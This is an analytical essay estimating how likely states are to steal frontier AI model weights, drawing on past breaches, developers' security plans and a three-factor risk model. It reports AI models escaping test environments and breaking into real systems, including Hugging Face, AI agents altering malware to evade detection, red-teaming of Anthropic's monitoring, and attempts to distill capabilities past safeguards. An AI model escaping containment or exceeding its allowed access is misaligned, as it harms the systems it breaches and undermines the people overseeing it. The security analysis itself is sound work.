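A second gap lasted much longer. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they were not running on conversations between its models and the contractors it hires to give feedback. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people took part, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so staff had no flags to review. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

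Anthropic failed to notice its missing classifiers for eleven months for much the same reason that Microsoft overlooked its old signing key. Each company assumed something was in place and did not check whether it was missing.

A researcher from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, welcomed the greater openness of Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap but pointed out that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

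### Anthropic's plans for 2027

Anthropic publishes dated security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) plans to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It added physical security to the list because it is starting to build its own data centers. It also wants central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and would use AI to search them for signs of intruders, disloyal employees and misbehaving models. Good records would address a problem in several earlier cases, where missing logs hampered investigators.

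Isolation, which RAND's SL5 requires, will be harder. Rosen also told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. All three could slow research. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after its first discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this reduced productivity, and had put off the matching physical protections. It plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

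Anthropic thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which would make them much more valuable to a thief. Its main deadline for improving security is mid-2027, so such models could arrive first, though the company expects to have met most of its security goals by the time they exist.

### What other developers have promised

The safety frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 set quite different targets for security:

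- **Google DeepMind** tied its recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.
- **OpenAI** required stronger controls for models above a "High" threshold of capability, including restricted access and outside audits. It did not name a RAND level.
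- **Meta** planned to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It would protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- **xAI** aimed to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who was not working for a state.

Only Google DeepMind's framework specified a security level meant to withstand attacks by states, and only for models that could do AI research by themselves. xAI's security target did not cover state attackers, and neither does Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. The wording of Meta's framework would allow the company to skip a protection that cost too much.

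Promises like these are weak evidence of how well a company is defended, because they describe what it aims to do and companies revise them often. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Still, a developer that doesn't aim to stop state hackers is unlikely to be able to.

### Known breaches at AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This was therefore an intrusion of middle depth, into internal documents and discussions.

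OpenAI believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so the case does not count as a state intrusion. OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI, however, so this conclusion is less certain than it would be if others had tested it. If one person could get that far, a well-resourced intelligence service probably could have too. An expert quoted in Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* warned that more sophisticated attackers might also plant hidden backdoors in AI companies, to keep control of them or to shut them down suddenly.

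In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic found a flaw in a data collection platform and used it to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It said nobody had reached model weights or customer data. Nothing in its account suggests the contractors were working for a state.

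The contractors could use Mythos Preview but did not have a copy of it. Every request went to Anthropic's computers, so the company could review the records afterward and end the access by canceling the key. thezvi thought the most serious danger was distillation, which means training another model on the answers and requires a lot of material. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the other model.

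Someone with the weights would escape these limits and the safeguards that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Claude Fable 5, which is sold to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. The difference is that classifiers block more requests from Fable 5's users. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports a third case, again involving OpenAI. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They did this through a bug-hunting program, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Companies use such programs to learn about flaws before attackers do, and participants normally stop once they have shown that a way in exists. The case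 therefore provides no evidence about the theft of weights.

The Hacktron case is better evidence of how much effort a breach takes. Hacktron's team had three people, far fewer than the ten professionals SL3 is supposed to withstand. But RAND's levels describe the protection of weights, and a company with a weak outer network could still guard its weights well. Bug-hunting programs also attract many teams, and the public hears mostly about those that succeed.

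### How developers compare with the earlier victims

Google and Microsoft are both major technology companies and developers of advanced AI models, so the record of intrusions applies to them directly. With the same half-case adjustment used for the panel, Microsoft's three known intrusions in 17 years imply a rate of about 0.21 a year, and Google's two imply about 0.15. These rates rest on very few cases, and both companies have since spent heavily on fixing what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from these two older companies in ways that mostly raise the risk, with one important exception.

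The exception is that AI developers have had less time to accumulate the kind of old systems that caused much of the damage at Microsoft. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. They also have fewer products to defend. They are growing so fast that this advantage may not last long. Anthropic was only about five years old when old instructions that nobody had revisited let its agents run without permission checks.

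OpenAI and Anthropic also have far fewer people than Microsoft. Microsoft's security program occupied the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, probably more people than the two companies employ combined. A smaller company doesn't need as many, but it still has to recognize the same intelligence services, as Microsoft did with Midnight Blizzard and Hewlett Packard Enterprise did not. OpenAI and Anthropic can quickly acquire some of the knowledge this requires by hiring from US intelligence.

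Young developers also depend more on other companies. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. Google and Microsoft account for five of the panel's eight known state intrusions, and Amazon for none. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the three will have a publicly known state intrusion in any year is about 28 percent. Most such intrusions would not reach a customer's models, and none of the five is known to have done so. The cloud providers may also protect their data centers better than a young company could protect its own, but a developer that uses all three depends on the security of each.

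Contractors and outside testers also create security risks. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview did so through a vendor's environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests because an outside evaluator's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. The models were the attackers in those incidents, but places outside Anthropic where its models run without safeguards would also interest a spy.

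Twitter and Microsoft each learned of an intrusion from government officials. According to Mehta, Rosen wants the US government to give AI developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. It is hard to judge whether this would give developers as much government support as the earlier victims had, because those companies' dealings with intelligence agencies are also largely secret.

The biggest difference may be what a spy could gain, because AI developers increasingly have valuable discoveries as well as models. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt the world's data, Faisal reported. A thief might need only a few internal documents to get such a discovery, rather than terabytes of model weights. At least half of the panel's known intrusions went deep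 enough to reach internal documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic have existed for a combined total of about 17 years. Even if neither had suffered a publicly known state intrusion in that time, this would be poor evidence that they are safer than the panel's companies. At the panel's rate of 5 percent a year, two companies would have about a 43 percent chance of going 17 combined years without a publicly known intrusion. The chance would be about 67 percent for the period since late 2022, when ChatGPT made AI developers obvious targets.

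## From a company breach to the theft of model weights

The intrusion rate is the first of three numbers needed to estimate how often states might steal model weights:

theft rate = intrusion rate × share of intruders who reach the weights × share of those who copy them out

### Estimating the three factors

Publicly known state intrusions occurred at a rate of about 5 percent a year across the panel of ten large technology companies. If between a quarter and a half of all intrusions become public, the true rate is 10 to 20 percent. The middle estimate here uses 15 percent. The low estimate uses 5 percent, which assumes that every intrusion becomes public. The high estimate uses 40 percent, roughly what Microsoft's three known cases imply if half of all intrusions stay hidden.

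The closest evidence for the second factor is the share of known intrusions that reached a company's most closely guarded asset. That share was one in eight (12 percent) within the panel and four in 13 (31 percent) among all cases where the depth of the intrusion is known.

Both figures probably overstate the true share, because deep intrusions are harder to keep secret. A company that loses its customers' keys, for example, has to warn them. If a quarter of all state intrusions became public, but half of the deepest ones did, the panel's eight known cases would represent 32 intrusions, and its one known loss of a guarded asset would represent two. The true share would then be two in 32, or 6 percent.

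The figure could also be too low if the intruders who get deepest are the most skilled and so the hardest to notice. If only one in ten of the deepest intrusions became public, the same calculation would give ten in 32, or 31 percent. The three estimates use 6, 12 and 30 percent.

Almost no direct evidence exists on the third factor. Signing keys and token seeds are small enough to copy in moments, so at Microsoft and RSA, reaching the asset was practically the same as stealing it. At SolarWinds, the intruders tampered with the build system and didn't need to copy it. The nearest precedent is Yahoo, where intruders copied data on at least 500 million accounts before anyone stopped them. The values used here (20, 50 and 80 percent) are guesses. The 20 percent value assumes that limits on outgoing data mostly work, and the 80 percent value assumes that they mostly fail.

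| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intrusions per developer per year | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Share that reach the weights | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that copy them out | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Thefts per developer per year | 0.06% | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| Chance of a theft in three years, one developer | 0.2% | 3% | 25% |
| Chance of at least one theft in three years, four developers | 0.7% | 10% | 68% |

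These figures are illustrative and no more reliable than the guesses behind them. The last row assumes that the four developers (for example OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are equally exposed.

### Which factor matters most

Changing one factor at a time, while keeping the other two at their middle values, gives these three-year ranges.

| Factor changed | Range | One developer | Four developers |
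|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion rate | 5% to 40% | 0.9% to 7% | 4% to 25% |
| Share that reach the weights | 6% to 30% | 1.3% to 7% | 5% to 24% |
| Share that copy them out | 20% to 80% | 1.1% to 4% | 4% to 16% |

The intrusion rate affects the estimate most, mainly because nobody knows how many intrusions stay hidden. But the third factor could matter more than the table suggests, because it could be far below 20 percent if developers' controls are very good. If those controls stopped 98 of every 100 attempts to copy the weights, the middle estimate for one developer would fall from 3 percent to 0.1 percent.

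The low and high columns are also extreme, because each assumes that all three middle values are wrong in the same direction. If the three errors are unrelated, a more reasonable range is about 0.5 to 11 percent for one developer and 2 to 36 percent for four.

### If the four developers' risks are linked

The 10 percent figure for four developers assumes that their risks are independent. If all the risk came through a shared supplier, and one operation would take all four companies' models or none, the figure would fall to 3 percent. If half of each developer's risk came through a shared supplier, it would be between 6 and 7 percent. The expected number of developers whose models are stolen is about 0.11 in all three cases, because linked thefts are less frequent but affect several developers at once.

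The uncertainty about which column is right also applies to all the developers together, because if states are better at this than the middle column assumes, they are probably better at it against every developer. Giving the middle column a 50 percent chance of being right, and the other two 25 percent each, results in a three-year chance of about 8 percent for one developer and 22 percent for four. Both figures are more than double the middle estimates because the high column raises the average so much.

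### Reasons to expect a higher risk than the record suggests

States may want model weights more than they wanted most of what the panel's companies had. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Sella Nevo said a frontier model's weights were worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. But a thief might struggle to make money from them. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price, so it wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model.

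A stolen model may also give its thief only a short lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best downloadable ones, a gap that has held for several years. In June 2026 a free Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This weakens the case for stealing a model already on sale. It matters much less for an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability, which an intelligence service could make good use of during a six-month lead.

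Weaker defenses are another reason to expect more thefts. Outside assessors reportedly place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and Nevo called the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure." He said outsiders rarely audit the built-in software of AI chips, and some common training tools come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments. However, Google and Microsoft train models with similar tools, and the panel's older companies also had plenty of insecure software. The argument still probably justifies a modest increase in the second factor, because the insecure tools are close to the weights.

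Developers also keep their weights in many places. RAND points out that customers need constant online access to a model, which limits how far a developer can isolate it, and every data center that serves them needs a working copy. If intruders had an independent 2 percent chance of reaching the copy at each of ten sites in a given year, they would have an 18 percent chance of reaching at least one. But a developer normally uses the same controls everywhere, so the risks are not independent. If those controls are sound, ten sites may be little riskier than one, though a flaw in them would expose all ten.

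### Reasons to expect a lower risk

The size of model weights should make copying them easier to notice, but it is less of an obstacle to a patient thief. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a figure of two terabytes. Copying that much over two months would mean transferring about 33 gigabytes a day, which is slower than streaming a high-definition film. Criminals already steal data on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group taking more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

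The size of model weights makes them harder to steal only if the developer also limits outgoing data. With an enforced cap of one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take more than five years. Anthropic lists such limits among its controls. But a cap must allow for answers sent to customers and for the developer's own transfers of new models between data centers. No developer appears to have published tests of how well its limits withstand a skilled attacker. Still, size combined with these limits is the best reason to think that weights are safer than the assets earlier victims lost.

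Even if few people can reach the weights, the risk of a leak can be high. In the 2024 interview, Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who is 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that at least one leaks them is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). Even with 99.9 percent confidence in each person, the chance would be 5 percent with 50 people and 63 percent with 1,000, which is roughly how many employees Dean assumed worked with the weights at a leading developer in late 2024.

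Nevo's calculation treats doubt about a person's trustworthiness as the chance that the person will steal, which probably exaggerates the danger. Known cases of states recruiting technology workers, such as Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter, are rare. Dean assumed that roughly 0.5 percent of employees with access to secrets were compromised, based on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. At that rate, a group of 50 employees with access has a 22 percent chance of including at least one spy. The three-step formula leaves out most of this risk, because an employee who already has access doesn't need to break in.

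Companies have also improved their defenses in response to breaches since 2009. Google rebuilt its internal network after Operation Aurora, and newer developers could start with hardware login keys and encrypted links between data centers. But attackers improved too, and four of the panel's eight known intrusions began in 2020 or later. The panel's rate already includes the years after most of these security improvements, so they do not justify lowering it much further.

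### Copying a model through its public service

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it is often legitimate. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) noted that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics routinely distill companies' models for research.

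US officials object to distillation done secretly and on a huge scale. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. The agencies considered distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop.

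Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's report, which attributes campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese developers. Anthropic gives its own counts of question-and-answer exchanges for five developers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
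| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a reason to make their methods look bad, but the US agencies' advisory supports the general picture.

Distillation probably reduces the demand for stolen weights, because a Chinese developer that can get close to the frontier by using fake accounts has less reason to want an intelligence service to steal Anthropic's. The distillation campaigns are also modest evidence that these developers didn't already have stolen weights. If Alibaba had held a copy of Claude's weights, it could have generated the answers on its own computers instead of collecting 151 million exchanges through accounts that Anthropic kept banning. This doesn't rule out a theft by an intelligence service that kept the weights to itself.

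Distillation is a poor substitute for theft when a state wants abilities that a developer restricts. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to other models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Theft may therefore be the only way to get the most dangerous abilities early. Developers are also working hard to block distillation, and each success makes the weights somewhat more attractive to steal. Distillation is a good reason to lower the estimated risk of theft for models on public sale, but it has little bearing on the risk to unreleased ones.

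### Whether past rates still hold

People did almost all the hacking in the panel's eight cases, but AI is changing that. Axios reported that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and the United Kingdom, warned in June 2026 that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers the campaign consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that read Microsoft's email. When security software detected the campaign's malware, AI agents modified it until the software no longer detected it. Less experienced hackers also benefited from AI. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude in an operation that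 found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

An intruder's speed may matter more to defenders than the intruder's skill. In one ShinyHunters case, a hacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Midnight Blizzard was inside Microsoft's email for more than six weeks before anyone noticed, and the intruders at Cloudflare had nine days. A company that depends on an employee following up an odd alert has much less chance of stopping an intruder who finishes in an afternoon. Limits on outgoing data don't have this weakness, because even an AI agent can't copy a file faster than the network allows.

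Defenders also have AI. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

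Anthropic's cases don't show how much AI has changed the overall rate of intrusions, because the company chose the most notable ones and can see only operations that use its own models. AI probably helps weaker groups most, since leading intelligence services already had skilled staff. But it could still let those services attack more targets at once, which would raise the rate. Doubling the rate would raise the middle three-year estimate from 3 to 5 percent for one developer and from 10 to 19 percent for four. If defenders' AI also halved the share of intruders who reach the weights, the two changes would cancel out. Attackers have probably gained more than defenders so far, because they can adopt new tools faster than a large company can fix all its old systems.

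### What experts and forecasters expect

For a 2024 study, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribery and physical break-ins. They asked 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts then revised the scores through several rounds of feedback and workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the final scores are rough averages of their opinions.

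Only eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so most don't require a state's resources. The experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers could do. RAND also thought its scores might be too low, partly because states may have methods that security experts don't know about.

These scores can't replace any of the three factors, because they are for a victim with only basic security, well below the level that assessors reportedly give OpenAI and Anthropic, and because a route counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. But they support the view that a determined state would have many ways to make progress, which fits a high intrusion rate better than a low one.

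Dean makes a more specific forecast in the AI 2027 scenario, where China steals the most advanced US model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. Dean reached this by judging how fast developers would improve their security and how much a rival would want their models. Dean expected developers to begin seriously restricting the flow of data out of their data centers in 2026, once their models became valuable enough to justify the cost. The forecast describes one plausible course of events and does not give a probability for the theft.

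Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops. They strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Over about five years, the middle column implies a 16 percent chance of at least one theft from four developers, and the high column implies 85 percent, so their views seem much closer to the high column. They may know about intrusions that never became public, which would justify raising the estimate. But people who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried about the issue than their colleagues, and we can't tell from their agreement how many of them reached that view independently.

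Prediction markets offer a little more evidence. On Manifold, where traders bet play money, a market on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose the theft of a model's weights by hackers before 2027 stood at 41 percent on May 9, 2026. Two automated accounts that had bet against it estimated 18 and about 25 percent, reasoning that an attack would have to succeed, take the weights themselves, and lead to a public announcement.

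For the same four companies over the remaining eight months of the year, even the high column implies only a 22 percent chance of a theft, announced or not. The market also counts attacks by criminals, which the calculation leaves out, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A small market with no real money at stake is weak evidence, and the market's 41 percent looks too high.

The forecast was much lower for a narrower question, whether evidence would confirm by the end of 2026 that the intruders at Hugging Face had copied any of OpenAI's model weights. Fourteen forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance at 7 percent on September 9. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, so the forecast has little bearing on theft by states.

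### How much the lack of known thefts should count

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier developer's weights, but this should lower the estimate only slightly. Four developers have accumulated about 16 developer-years since late 2022, over which the middle column implies 0.14 thefts and the high column about 1.5. A developer might never notice that someone had copied its weights, so we assume that only a quarter of thefts would have become public by now. The chance of hearing about none would then be 96 percent if the middle column is right and 68 percent if the high column is right. If the high column initially had a 25 percent chance of being right, that chance would fall to about 19 percent, and the combined three-year estimate for four developers would fall from 22 to 19 percent. If every theft became public, the combined estimate would fall to 11 percent. Even that calculation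 may give too much weight to the lack of known thefts, since the models of 2023 were worth far less to a thief than those of 2026.
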